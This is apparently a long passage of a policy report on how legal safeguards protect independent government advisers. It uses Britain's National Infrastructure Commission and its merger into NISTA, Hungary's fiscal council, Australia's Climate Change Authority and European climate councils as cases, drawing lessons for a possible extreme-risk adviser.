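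The reports' subject also limits what they can achieve. They estimate what a disaster might cost the Treasury, and the Treasury can answer by describing how it would borrow the money. The OBR's remit does not cover whether hospitals have enough ventilators. Because it is barred from considering alternative policies, it also cannot compare the cost of a disaster with the cost of a particular way to prevent it.

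The duty to reply also does not guarantee that anyone will read the reply. The Treasury has a year to respond to the fiscal risks report, by which time the next one is due. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* asked the government to make time for Parliament to debate the report so that it gets the attention it needs. Ministers pay close attention to the Budget forecast because they need it by a fixed date, but they can present a Budget without replying to the fiscal risks report.

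## The National Infrastructure Commission, an adviser without a statute

The National Infrastructure Commission did similar work to the Climate Change Committee, and ministers made it similar promises, but no Act of Parliament required them to keep those promises. From 2015 to 2025 it assessed Britain's long-term needs in transport, energy, water, flood defences, waste and digital networks. Ministers never formally answered its last full assessment, and a new government closed it without needing a vote in Parliament.

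### The bill that left it out

The Chancellor, George Osborne, announced the commission on 5 October 2015, and it began work in interim form. The Treasury then consulted on making it permanent. According to HM Treasury's *National Infrastructure Commission* (2016), an overwhelming number of respondents wanted Parliament to create it by Act, and they often named the Climate Change Committee and the OBR as models. Of those who answered the question, 94 per cent wanted a deadline for the government to reply to each assessment.

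In May 2016 the Treasury agreed to a law that would give ministers no more than 12 months to respond to the National Infrastructure Commission's recommendations. Those they accepted would become "Endorsed Recommendations" and official policy. Regulators would have to take them into account and explain how they had done so, and the commission would report on delivery every year.

The Queen's Speech that month included a Neighbourhood Planning and Infrastructure Bill to do this. The Construction Index's *Where now for the National Infrastructure Commission?* (2016) reported that by September the bill had become the Neighbourhood Planning Bill and no longer mentioned the commission. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, ministers said they wanted the bill to "focus on essential planning measures". That explains why they left the commission out of this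 bill, but not why they never introduced another. Osborne, the plan's sponsor, had also lost his job in July.

His successor, Philip Hammond, made the commission an executive agency of the Treasury in January 2017. An executive agency has its own chief executive and budget but remains legally part of its department. The Construction Index's *Treasury keeps Infrastructure Commission tightly under its wing* (2017) suggested that being so close to the Treasury might hinder the commission's independence. The Institute for Government recommended turning it into the more independent kind of body that the Treasury had originally planned.

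### What ministers promised instead

The commission's independence depended on a charter and a more detailed framework document, both of which ministers could rewrite. In the 2021 version of HM Treasury's *Charter for the National Infrastructure Commission*, the government promised to accept or reject every recommendation, give reasons when it disagreed and, where appropriate, propose an alternative. It would reply within six months in the vast majority of cases, "and never longer than a year".

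On paper this was a better promise than the one in the Climate Change Act, under which ministers must answer yearly progress reports but need not justify each refusal. The commission also had complete discretion over its methods, conclusions and public statements. Its chair, Sir John Armitt, wrote after it closed that ministers and officials had put no pressure on its executives to change their conclusions. The lack of a statute doesn't seem to have compromised what the commission wrote.

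The commission had less freedom to choose its subjects than the Climate Change Committee. The government set the topics of the commission's shorter studies after hearing its views. In 2016 the Treasury also barred it from reopening decisions ministers had already made about projects or about airport capacity in south-east England. The Climate Change Committee has no such restriction, as its public warning about Heathrow showed.

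### The fiscal remit

The commission also had to keep its recommendations within a limit on public investment in economic infrastructure, called the fiscal remit. The Treasury first set this at 1.0 to 1.2 per cent of GDP a year from 2020 to 2050. The Chancellor raised it to between 1.1 and 1.3 per cent for 2025 to 2055 in HM Treasury's *Remit letter to the National Infrastructure Commission* (2021). According to the Institution of Civil Engineers, the limit also had to cover maintenance, renewals and projects the government had already promised to fund.

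With a GDP of £3 trillion, the later range would be £33 billion to £39 billion a year. If maintenance and existing promises took up £36 billion of this, the commission could recommend new schemes costing up to £3 billion a year, but to go further it would have to propose dropping something else. The rule was even tighter in the near term. For years in which departments already had budgets, HM Treasury's *Fiscal Remit 2016* (2016) required the commission to explain how those budgets could cover any extra spending it recommended.

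The remit made the commission's advice harder to dismiss, because a Chancellor could hardly call a programme unaffordable when its total cost fell within a limit the Treasury had chosen. Ministers could still reject a particular railway, but they had to argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. The Treasury considered a similar cap on the effect on household bills, concluded that it would be "virtually unworkable", and asked the commission to publish that effect instead.

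The drawback is that the commission could not recommend a programme above the limit, even if it thought the country was investing too little. An adviser on extreme risks might well conclude that the country was investing too little in preparedness. It could get most of the benefit of a fiscal remit by publishing a programme within the Treasury's limit and a separate account of the dangers that programme would leave uncovered.

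### Late replies

The commission published its first National Infrastructure Assessment in July 2018. The government gave its full reply about 28 months later, in November 2020, alongside a National Infrastructure Strategy. A general election and the pandemic explain some of the delay, but more than a year had passed before either.

The second assessment came out in October 2023. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Infrastructure Progress Review 2024* (2024), published shortly before Rishi Sunak called the 2024 election, noted that the commission was still waiting for a formal response. The government had promised to respond within a year, but that deadline passed in October 2024, three months after Labour took office. The commission closed at the end of March 2025 without a reply. Ministers addressed several of its recommendations in their ten-year infrastructure strategy that June,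 but the strategy was not the point-by-point answer they had promised.

The government responded faster on a smaller subject. In July 2025 the energy department accepted every recommendation in the commission's final major study, on local electricity networks, about five months after publication. The commission no longer existed by then, so it could not check whether the department followed through.

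The National Infrastructure Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025) reported that the government had endorsed 84 per cent of the commission's recommendations from the previous five years, above its target of 80 per cent. This is the best available figure for acceptance, but it is difficult to interpret. Ministers had never formally answered the second assessment, so the commission must either have left those recommendations out or counted some looser form of agreement. An adviser that has to stay within the Treasury's spending limit will also probably make proposals the Treasury can accept, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

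The government can also endorse a recommendation without carrying it out, and none of the performance measures in that annual report counted how many it had carried out. The yearly progress reviews covered delivery sector by sector. In 2024 the commission described "mixed progress", with digital networks expanding, too few homes switching to electric heating, and changes in rail policy creating uncertainty. The Construction Index's *Government promises 'new era' for UK infrastructure delivery* (2025) was harsher, arguing that the cancellation of both northern legs of the HS2 railway, among other things, showed how easily governments could ignore the commission.

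### The merger with the Infrastructure and Projects Authority

Labour announced in May 2024, while still in opposition, that it would merge the commission with the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, a government unit that supported and reviewed major projects. Almost immediately, the commission began publishing less and seeking less work with parliamentary committees, and it cancelled its stakeholder survey. In its last financial year it spent 19 per cent less than its £6 million budget. Its five publications that year included a paper on resilience standards, which it had first proposed in 2020. The new government shelved a study of self-driving transport that the previous government had requested.

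The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) replaced both bodies on 1 April 2025. Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, had praised the commission's "excellent strategic reports" but argued that governments had failed to build what it recommended. He hoped that combining strategy and delivery would close that gap. The UK government's *Government ushers in new era for UK infrastructure delivery* cited an analysis of 20,000 projects in which the best-planned had 20 per cent lower costs. This is a good argument for planning, but an independent commission can plan too. The National Infrastructure Commission's final annual report gives a better argument for the merger, which is that it brings key infrastructure decisions closer to the Treasury's spending decisions.

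The commissioners became the first members of an expert council that advises NISTA. The table compares the council's position with the commission's and with the Act that ministers planned in 2016. The last column draws on HM Treasury and the Cabinet Office's *NISTA Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| | Planned Act | Commission's charter | NISTA's expert council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's reply | Within 12 months, by law | Usually within six months, at most a year | No public reply |
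| Who appoints members | Chancellor | Chancellor | Chief Secretary to the Treasury |
| Control over its work | Government sets the topics of specific studies | Same, with complete discretion over conclusions | Cannot set NISTA's programme or priorities |
| Checking progress | Yearly report on delivery, by law | Yearly public report | Advice on an annual report to ministers |
| How ministers can end it | Ask Parliament to change the law | Their own decision | Their own decision |

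The merger kept most of the commission's staff and expertise but ended its right to criticise the government in public. A version of comply or explain remains inside the new arrangement. If the council disagrees with NISTA's chief executive, its views can go to the Chief Secretary with the chief executive's explanation of the disagreement, but Parliament and the public need not see either. Council members must also pass media enquiries to the Treasury and their own chair.

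### NISTA's record so far

NISTA has quickly put some of the commission's ideas into practice. Ministers published the ten-year strategy within three months of NISTA's launch, and in July 2025 NISTA published a list of planned projects, in line with the commission's recommendations. ICE reported that the value of the listed work had grown from £530 billion to £718 billion and praised the extra detail on jobs and skills. This gives Jones's argument some support, although a new government that wanted a strategy might have produced one with the commission still in place.

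The same article, however, suggested that NISTA was less independent than the commission and questioned whether it had enough authority to change how departments behave. It called the 2027 update of the strategy a key test. NISTA is also due to continue the commission's periodic assessments of national needs, so it will have to judge a strategy it is responsible for carrying out.

NISTA's review of 189 major government projects, published in July 2026, listed 29 as green, 109 as amber and 34 as red, the rating for the most serious problems (NISTA, 2026). Among the 68 infrastructure and construction projects, 72 per cent were amber or red, according to BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* (2026). NISTA deserves little of the credit or blame, because it had existed for only one year and these projects take nearly 15 years on average.

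The review is evidence that a government unit can publish unflattering information about the government. But the officials in charge of each project supplied its rating unless NISTA had recently supported or reviewed it, and departments approved all the data. The Chief Secretary wrote a foreword. In April 2026 NISTA reduced the number of projects it oversees to about 80 and left departments to supervise the rest. NISTA can now concentrate on the most difficult projects, but the others get less outside scrutiny.

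The expert council had a slow start. The former commissioners' terms ran out by the end of 2025, and the government appointed Julia Prescot as chair in February 2026. NISTA announced in September that five more members had started on 1 July. The council therefore seems to have had no members besides its chair for most of the first half of the year.

### Whether an Act would have saved it

If ministers had needed a repeal bill, MPs or peers could have tried to amend it, perhaps to keep the deadline for replies. But the government would very probably have won. The merger was a manifesto commitment, Labour had a majority of more than 150 in the House of Commons, and by convention the House of Lords does not block manifesto bills.

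An Act would also have left the Chancellor in control of important decisions about the commission. While the government still planned to legislate, the environmental think tank E3G argued in *National Infrastructure Commission must have substantive independence* that a statute would provide a degree of formal independence, but that the Chancellor would still write the commission's remit. The Chancellor would also have chosen the commissioners.

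The commission had other weaknesses that the planned Act would not have fixed. The fiscal remit limited what the commission could recommend but did not oblige ministers to invest. No law set a standard for, say, flood protection that ministers would breach by ignoring the commission's advice, so campaigners had no legal target like a carbon budget to enforce in court.

It also lacked a public constituency. Its closest followers were engineers, investors and officials, and many of them cared more about getting things built than about the adviser's place in government. In the government's announcement, ICE's policy director called the merger "a huge opportunity", and an energy trade body and an engineering company also welcomed it. Ministers naturally chose supporters to quote, but these organisations might have been expected to defend the commission. The Climate Change Committee, by contrast,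 can count on environmental groups that are willing to sue the government over climate policy.

A statute would not have prevented the commission's decline in its final year either, which began with an opposition party's promise. A credible threat of repeal could weaken a statutory adviser in much the same way, because experts may not want to join it and departments have less reason to cooperate.

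The case for a statute is stronger on replies. Ministers answered every yearly report from the Climate Change Committee between 2019 and 2025. In the same period, they did not answer the commission's first assessment until November 2020, and they never formally answered the second. An infrastructure assessment covers decades of public investment, so it is harder to answer than a yearly progress report, but New Zealand's experience suggests that a prompt reply is possible. Its infrastructure commission, Te Waihanga, which Parliament created by an Act in 2019, launched a national plan in early 2026. Te Waihanga's *Government responds to National Infrastructure Plan* (2026) records that the government had answered each of the plan's 16 recommendations and 10 priority areas by mid-June.

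## Appointments, tenure and money, and Australia's failed abolition bill

Unlike the National Infrastructure Commission, Australia's Climate Change Authority had a statute to protect it. A new government set out to abolish it in 2013 but could not get its bill through the Senate. The Authority survived, but within about a year it had lost four of its nine members and roughly two-thirds of its staff. An Act that creates an adviser therefore also needs rules on who appoints the members, how long they serve, who sets the budget and what information they can demand.

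The nearest thing to an agreed standard for such rules is the *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It lists 22 principles for fiscal councils and parliamentary budget offices. Countries only have to take them into account, and a few don't suit other kinds of adviser. For example, the principles would keep a fiscal council out of "normative policy-making", while the Climate Change Committee regularly recommends policies. But most of the principles concern independence and apply just as well to a body that advises on pandemics.

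### Choosing and removing members

A minister with sole power to appoint an adviser's members can choose allies. The OECD says governments should select leaders on merit, against stated qualifications and without regard to party, and suggests giving a parliamentary committee a role. A committee with a veto can stop a bad appointment, but it can't do much about a minister who nominates nobody. The Treasury Committee's veto did not prevent a long vacancy at the OBR after Richard Hughes resigned. The Climate Change Committee had an interim chair for about two years after Lord Deben left in 2023. A statute could let the parliamentary committee choose from a shortlist if the minister missed a deadline for nominating someone.

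Long, staggered terms prevent a new government from replacing everyone at once. If an advisory body has six members on six-year terms, with one term ending each year, a new government would need four years to appoint a majority. If all six terms ended together, it could appoint a majority immediately. The OECD recommends fixing the length and number of terms in law, and says that terms longer than the electoral cycle may strengthen independence. A single, non-renewable term also means that members have no reason to please a minister in the hope of reappointment. Staggering doesn't help if several members resign together or the government leaves vacant seats unfilled.

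The OECD also wants the law to state the grounds and process for dismissal. Such a law stops a minister from sacking a member over an unwelcome report. But the minister can still make the job so frustrating that the member leaves, as happened in Australia. A government with a large enough majority can also change the law and end every member's term.

### Money, staff and information

The OECD is vague about funding. It says resources must be "commensurate" with the adviser's mandate, and it admitted in its 2022 review of the principles that it needed better evidence on how much is enough. A multi-year budget makes it harder for a minister to respond to a critical report by cutting the adviser's funding the following year, but it offers no protection once it expires or if a new government reopens it.

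The OECD's more useful suggestion is to treat an adviser's budget like an audit office's. In Britain, a group of MPs called the Public Accounts Commission examines the National Audit Office's budget before the House of Commons votes on it. Parliament could approve an extreme-risk adviser's budget in the same way, so that the departments the adviser criticises would not decide how much it can spend.

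An adviser also needs the freedom to hire its own staff. If it borrows officials, their departments can call them back, and some officials may hesitate to criticise a department they will soon return to. Even permanent staff will look for other jobs if they doubt that the adviser will exist next year.

A legal right to information stops a department from refusing outright, but it is less effective against delays, partial answers and arguments about what the right covers. Kevin Page, Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer, went to the Federal Court in 2012 over his right to see departments' plans for spending cuts. The court dismissed his application in 2013 without settling which documents the departments had to give him. The OECD wants the law to define any restrictions on access, and accepts that security clearance for staff may be necessary.

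Limits on ministerial direction stop ministers from dictating an adviser's conclusions, but ministers can still keep the adviser busy with requests or set up another group to give them different advice. The OECD therefore says a fiscal council should set its own work programme and be able to publish reports on its own initiative, within its mandate.

### Britain and Canada compared

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer analyses the public finances for Parliament. The table compares the office's legal protections with those of the two main British advisers.

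| Safeguard | Climate Change Committee | Office for Budget Responsibility | Parliamentary Budget Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The UK and devolved governments together | The Chancellor | The cabinet, after consulting party leaders |
| Who can veto | No one in Parliament | The Treasury Committee, for the three people responsible for the forecast | Both Houses of Parliament |
| Length of term | Set in each appointment | Five years, renewable once | Seven years, renewable up to 14 in total |
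| Dismissal | By the governments, on listed grounds | By the Chancellor, on listed grounds and with the Treasury Committee's consent | By the cabinet, for cause, if both Houses ask |
| Money | Grants from the UK and devolved governments | Multi-year budget from the Treasury | Yearly budget, submitted through the Speakers of both Houses |
| Staff | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Right to information | No general right | Broad legal right, subject to other laws on disclosure | Legal right with exceptions, including cabinet secrets |
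| Ministerial direction | Possible, but not on the content of advice | Guidance through the Charter, but not on methods | None |

The Climate Change Committee has the weakest protection on paper, but it has one safeguard the others lack. Four governments share control over its appointments, and they are often led by different parties, so a UK minister would find it hard to pack the committee. An adviser on extreme risks could have the same arrangement, since the devolved governments run the health services that would deal with a pandemic.

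Canada's office had much less protection when Page took it over in 2008. He worked inside the Library of Parliament, and the cabinet could dismiss him at will. Parliament created the present rules in 2017, but they still let the cabinet appoint an interim officer for up to six months without a vote in either House. It did so in September 2025, when Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended and no permanent successor was ready.

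Reformers can use the principles to find such gaps before a bill becomes law. In a submission on a bill for the Northern Ireland Fiscal Council, the OECD (2025) checked the text against each principle. It criticised the bill because it set out no framework for the council's work with the legislature and gave the council no role in communicating with the media and the public. These omissions matter because an adviser that nobody hears from will have few defenders when a minister wants to cut its budget.

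### Hungary's fiscal council

Hungary's original fiscal council had strong legal protection. Under a 2008 law, parliament elected its three members for single nine-year terms, and the council had its own economists. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority. The council then criticised the new government's budget plans. At the end of the year parliament removed the funding for the council's staff and changed the law on its membership.

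Under the new law, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office sit on the council, and the country's president appoints the chair. The first chair, Zsigmond Járai, had been finance minister in Orbán's first government. The original members' long terms protected them only while parliament chose not to change the law.

Hungary's 2011 constitution then required the council's consent before parliament could pass a budget, a power the OBR does not have. This made the council formally stronger, but it was still much less useful as a check than before, because a council that has lost its analysts and independent members is unlikely to use a veto against the government.

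Legal safeguards probably could not have saved the council from a government with that majority. This may be why the OECD's list begins with support from across the political spectrum, which no statute can guarantee.

### Australia's abolition bill

Australia's Climate Change Authority began work in July 2012 under the Climate Change Authority Act 2011. Talberg and Loynes (2013), in *Bills Digest no. 25 2013–14*, a briefing for members of parliament, noted that the Authority followed the model of Britain's Climate Change Committee. It was to have nine part-time members, including the government's Chief Scientist. The minister could direct it on general matters, but not on the conduct or content of its reviews. For several of its regular reviews, the minister had to give both Houses a response to every recommendation within six months.

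The Act therefore dealt well with ministerial interference and government replies. But it let the government appoint the members, and the Authority depended on the yearly budget for funding.

The Labor government had created the Authority as part of a package that put a price on carbon emissions. Tony Abbott's conservative Coalition won the September 2013 election after promising to repeal the carbon price, and that November it introduced a bill to abolish the Authority. It argued that the Authority existed mainly to service the carbon price and would have no purpose without it. Abolition would save A$22.2 million by mid-2017.

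The argument was partly right, because the Authority had to recommend pollution caps for the carbon pricing scheme. But it also reviewed the country's renewable energy target and advised on national emissions targets, work Australia would need even without a carbon price. The bill handed the regular reviews to the minister. It also amended three other Acts to delete the provisions on recommendations and the government's duty to answer them.

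In 2011, a Coalition senator suggested that existing public bodies could do the Authority's work. Talberg and Loynes pointed out that this would be difficult for one such body, the national science agency CSIRO, because under its charter staff are not to debate the merits of government policies in public.

Few people outside the environmental movement and the clean energy business defended the Authority. A Senate committee received 37 submissions on the whole repeal package. Most did not comment on the Authority, and eleven opposed its abolition. Businesses generally cared less about the Authority than about what would happen to its reviews.

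The Senate rejected the bill by 38 votes to 32, as RegFollower reported. The government tried again in June 2014 with a bill containing identical provisions, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Inquiry into the Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* (2014). The House of Representatives passed it within three days. The new senators who took their seats on 1 July included three from the party of Clive Palmer, a mining businessman.

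They Vote For You's *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* (2014) records one division on the carbon price bills, on 10 July, that the Coalition won by 38 to 33 with the votes of Palmer's three senators. If they had switched sides, the Coalition would have lost by 36 to 35.

Palmer agreed to support repealing the carbon price but not abolishing the Authority. He also wanted the Authority to study whether Australia should have an emissions trading scheme, and the government agreed to extend the Authority's funding. Parliament repealed the carbon price that month. The abolition bill got no further than a Senate debate on 10 July and lapsed when the session ended in April 2016, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* (2014).

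The Act saved the Authority only because the government did not control the Senate, which can block a bill outright. A British adviser could not count on the same protection, because the House of Lords can normally delay a bill from the Commons by only about a year.

### How the Authority shrank

The government still decided whom to appoint and how much money to request. In The Conversation's *Ignored by the government, shrunk by resignations*, a serving member wrote in 2015 that ministers had made clear they would not listen to the Authority's advice. Four members resigned, and the government left their seats empty for more than a year. The others stayed because they believed the Authority served parliament and the public as well as ministers.

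Staff left too, and the budget fell. According to the 2013 bill's estimates, abolishing the Authority would have saved A$7.3 million in 2015–16, the amount it would otherwise have cost. The Authority received A$3.6 million that year, about half that amount.

| Financial year (July to June) | Staff and money |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 32 staff |
| 2013–14 | 18 staff at the end of the year |
| 2014–15 | About a dozen staff at one point; no new money in the budget, but A$3.6 million from "related parties", probably other parts of government |
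| 2015–16 | About 25 staff in September and 16 the following June; A$3.6 million from the budget |
| 2016–17 | Budget money for the first six months only |
| 2022–23 | Budget promises A$47 million over four years |
| 2023–24 | A$11.7 million received |
| 2024–25 | 61 staff at the end of the year; A$13.7 million received |
| 2026–27 | Budget provides for 65 staff |

The early staff figures come mainly from the Parliament of Australia and the later ones from the Authority's annual reports. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because the Authority sometimes borrowed people from other agencies.

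The Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2015–16* describes how the Authority operated while the government still planned to wind it up. Because of that plan, the Authority put off replacing its administrative systems. Its chief executive had been acting in the job since April 2015. In 2015–16 it spent about A$2 million more than its income, drawing on money left over from 2013–14. The environment department, whose policies it reviewed, had to promise to help the Authority with its debts until September 2017. The Authority was also about to move from Melbourne to Canberra, which gave staff another reason to leave.

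Although the 2011 Act stopped ministers from abolishing the Authority, it did not stop them from withholding the money it needed, and the Senate could do little about that. The Senate had rejected the first abolition bill and let the second lapse, but the Authority's funding came from the yearly bill for the government's ordinary running costs, which the constitution does not let the Senate amend. Senators could have asked the House to change the bill, or rejected it entirely, but few would hold up the national budget over an agency with 16 staff.

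They could also go elsewhere for advice. In 2015 Abbott's government set up a group in the Prime Minister's department to advise on Australia's target for the Paris climate summit. The Authority recommended cutting emissions by 40 to 60 per cent from 2000 levels by 2030. The government chose a target equivalent to a cut of 19 to 22 per cent. The serving member who wrote in *The Conversation* thought the Authority's advice had still been useful, because people widely used it to judge the government's target. He also believed it had influenced policy on vehicle emissions and international permits. This is an insider's view, but it suggests that even a weakened adviser can make a government's choice easier to criticise.

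The chair, Bernie Fraser, a former head of the Treasury and governor of the central bank, resigned that September. The Conversation's *Bernie Fraser quits Climate Change Authority after difficulties with Hunt* reported that poor relations with the environment minister, Greg Hunt, had apparently worn him down. Because he resigned, rules on dismissal did not help him.

The government appointed Wendy Craik to the Climate Change Authority in October 2015, and she became chair the following May, according to the Authority's *Annual Report 2017–18*. In August 2016 the Authority published its final report on the climate policies Australia should adopt. Some members refused to sign it and wrote a minority report. In The Conversation's *The Climate Change Authority report*, they argued that their colleagues had ignored the limit on the total emissions Australia could release by 2050 while doing its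 fair share.

The government's appointments did not stop the Authority's majority from recommending an "emissions intensity scheme" for power stations, which ministers indicated they would reject. The economist John Quiggin resigned in March 2017, the third member to leave in about two months. Quiggin (2017), in *My resignation from the Climate Change Authority*, said his immediate reason was the government's failure to respond to the 2016 report "as legally required". If he was right about the law, ministers had neglected both the Authority and their duty to respond to it, and the Authority could not make them comply.

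### The revival and the 2035 target

Labor returned to office in May 2022. Its first budget, in October, gave the Authority A$47 million over four years and A$13 million a year after that. RenewEconomy reported that this would let the Authority more than triple its staff. The main benefit of blocking the abolition bill was probably that the Authority still existed in law, so the new government could rebuild it with money and new appointments instead of creating another body.

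The Climate Change Act 2022 also gave the Authority the job of advising on the climate policy statement that the minister must make to parliament each year, and on the emissions targets Australia submits under the Paris Agreement. A minister who departs from the Authority's advice must explain why to parliament. These duties resemble those under Britain's Climate Change Act and give ministers a regular reason to ask for the Authority's work.

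The Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) says that the government accepted, at least in principle, seven of the ten recommendations in the Authority's 2024 progress report. The Authority then advised a cut of 62 to 70 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035, and the government adopted that range in September 2025, so ministers had no departure from the advice to explain. A future minister could aim for 62 per cent and still claim to be following the advice, even though emissions would be more than a quarter higher than with a 70 per cent cut.

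Labor had also tried to give the Authority wider political support by appointing Matt Kean as chair for five years in August 2024. Kean had been Treasurer of New South Wales for the Liberal Party, the larger party in the Coalition, but his appointment did not win over the opposition. In February 2025, a few months before an election, the Authority published research on nuclear power, which the Coalition wanted Australia to build. It estimated that relying on nuclear power and running coal plants for longer could add at least 2 billion tonnes to the country's emissions. No minister or parliamentary committee had requested the study.

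Before the election, the Coalition promised to end the Authority's self-initiated research and cut its main budget by 20 per cent. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Cease duplicative research activities of the Climate Change Authority* (2025) put the saving at A$2.8 million a year. The Coalition called the research duplicative, and some overlap with the work of other public bodies is plausible. The environment department told the budget office that it could not separate the cost of this research from that of the Authority's other work, so the 20 per cent was not an estimate of what the research cost. The cut might also have affected the reviews required by law.

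The Coalition lost, and the Authority kept its budget. CPSU's *2026–27 Budget Staffing Table* (2026), compiled by the main public service union, shows its staffing unchanged at 65. The Coalition has since hardened its opposition to the policies the Authority advises on. In November 2025 the Liberal Party dropped its commitment to net zero by 2050, the goal behind much of the Authority's advice. A future Coalition government could return to its 2025 plan for the Authority in an ordinary budget, without repealing either Act.

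## Climate councils in other countries

Australia's Climate Change Authority was an early copy of Britain's Climate Change Committee, and many more followed. The Finnish Climate Change Panel's *Overview of national climate change advisory councils* (2019) counted roughly a dozen expert councils. In 2021 the British committee helped launch the International Climate Councils Network, which now says it has 30 members. In August 2026 the network's *Members* page listed bodies from 26 countries and the European Union. Some of them advise a state or province, and Germany's council is only an observer.

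There is no agreed worldwide total of climate councils because the count depends on what qualifies as one. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Climate Policy Councils* (2021) forecast that the network would start with more than 40 members. The network's current list omits Australia's federal Authority and two Maltese bodies that, according to Malta's Climate Action Authority (2025), joined in June 2025.

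The model is still spreading. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland over its climate policy, and the Council of Europe committee that supervises the judgment has since invited the Swiss government to consider setting up an independent adviser. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026) compares nine councils to help with the design of a Swiss one. Greenpeace International commissioned the paper from Averchenkova, a climate governance researcher at the London School of Economics. Her descriptions of each country's rules are useful, but she starts from the view that such bodies work.

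### What changed in the copying

The British committee consists of experts, recommends targets, assesses progress and receives a reply from ministers. Few countries copied all of this.

Some councils are not made up of experts. The Global Challenges Foundation distinguishes scientific councils from forums for interest groups and from committees of ministries. The International Climate Councils Network's *How to Create a Climate Council* describes South Africa's Presidential Climate Commission, which brings together representatives of different groups under the country's president. Forgione (2025) links such differences to political culture, since some countries traditionally rely on experts and others expect wider participation. A forum may be better at building agreement, but it is badly placed to tell a government that it is failing, especially if the head of that government chairs the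 forum.

Ireland's council mixes the two types. Several of its 13 members hold their seats because of their other jobs, and critics say this has made it harder for the council to recommend deeper cuts in farming emissions. An extreme-risk adviser would have the same problem if its members included the heads of the agencies responsible for preparedness.

The councils' mandates also vary. The Ecologic Institute's *Climate governance systems in Europe* distinguishes the roles of "watchdog", "advisor" and "convenor". Denmark's council has all three, because the law also requires it to run a public forum on climate policy. The councils in Ireland, New Zealand and the EU recommend targets or carbon budgets, as Britain's does. Those in Germany, Sweden and France mainly check whether policies fit targets that politicians have already chosen.

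The duty to respond was often lost. The table compares seven councils.

| Council | Legal basis | Deadline for the government's reply | What follows a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Climate Act 2020 | Reply comes in the minister's yearly climate programme | The minister must assess the gap and present new measures if the target looks out of reach |
| Sweden | Government ordinance, alongside the Climate Act 2017 | None | No duty to act |
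| Germany | Federal Climate Change Act 2019 | None | The government must adopt measures after two consecutive yearly findings of a projected overshoot |
| Ireland | Climate Act 2015, strengthened in 2021 | No direct duty to reply to the council | A parliamentary committee can take up the council's report |
| France | Decree, then Energy and Climate Act, both 2019 | Six months | The government must explain its response |
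| New Zealand | Zero Carbon Act 2019 | Three months, which a 2026 bill would extend | The government must respond |
| European Union | European Climate Law 2021 | None | No duty to act |

Ireland is hard to classify. Averchenkova counts it among the countries whose governments must respond, but elsewhere calls the duty indirect. The Irish government does have to give reasons if it departs from the climate council's proposed carbon budget, as the British comply-or-explain rule requires in Britain.

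The councils differ even more in resources than in legal duties. Averchenkova puts the staff at about 80 in New Zealand (in 2023–24), 65 in Britain, 28 in Denmark, four in Sweden and three in Germany. A council with three or four staff can check the government's calculations, but it could hardly produce the policy-by-policy scores that the British committee publishes.

### Germany's overshoot rule

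The German government does not have to respond to its Council of Experts on Climate Change, and Averchenkova thinks this has limited the council's influence. But German law gives some of the council's findings a legal effect that British progress reports do not have.

Under the 2019 Act, each sector of the economy, such as transport or buildings, had a yearly emissions limit. The original rule worked as follows:

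1. In March, the Federal Environment Agency reported the previous year's emissions.
2. The council had one month to check the figures.
3. If a sector had exceeded its limit, the ministry in charge of it had three months to propose an emergency programme that would bring it back on course.
4. The council checked the savings the ministry claimed, and the cabinet then had to adopt measures as soon as possible.

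The law had already established that the overshoot mattered and named the ministry that had to deal with it, so the council did not need to persuade anyone of its importance.

The rule still depended on ministries making a serious attempt to comply. Transport exceeded its limit for 2021, and in the summer of 2022 the transport ministry proposed a programme that the council judged plainly inadequate. Transport exceeded its limit again the following year. Environmental groups sued, and in November 2023 a higher administrative court in Berlin ordered the government to adopt emergency programmes for transport and buildings. The government appealed and continued its effort to change the law. Volker Wissing, the transport minister, warned that the existing rule could force him to ban driving at weekends.

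The reform took effect in July 2024. The duty to act now arises only if the council finds, two years in a row, that projected emissions for the whole economy up to 2030 exceed the limit. The government as a whole must then adopt measures.

Suppose transport exceeds its old limit by 10 million tonnes while power stations emit 15 million tonnes less than theirs. The 2019 rule required the transport ministry to produce a programme in this case, but the new rule requires no action from it as long as the projected total stays within the budget.

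There is a reasonable case for this, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever sector emits it, and projections can reveal a problem before it happens. But no single minister is now responsible for an overshoot, and the government gets an extra year before it has to act. If the council found a projected overshoot in the spring of 2027 and again in 2028, the government would have little more than two years left to affect the 2030 total.

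The new rule also makes the duty to act depend heavily on one forecast. In June 2024 the council concluded that Germany would exceed its budget to 2030. In May 2025 it concluded that Germany would just stay within the budget, largely because the pandemic and a weak economy had cut emissions earlier in the decade. The duty to act therefore did not arise, although transport and buildings were still well off course.

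### Denmark's duty to act

Danish law commits the country to cutting emissions by 70 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Every year the Danish Council on Climate Change assesses whether the government's policies are likely to meet Denmark's targets. The climate minister must also make an assessment, and must present new measures if the country looks unlikely to meet the targets. Parliament then examines the council's assessment, the minister's response and the proposed measures, and can demand more.

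Averchenkova describes this as a duty to act when the council finds that policies risk falling short. Her more detailed account of the Act suggests a weaker duty, because the minister makes a separate assessment after the council's finding and before the duty applies. A minister who is more optimistic than the council can argue that no new measures are needed.

The duty also doesn't guarantee that the measures will be good enough. A minister can present a measure that relies on technology nobody has built at scale. In February 2021 the council found that the government had not yet shown how it would reach the 2030 target, even though ministers had announced a series of climate agreements.

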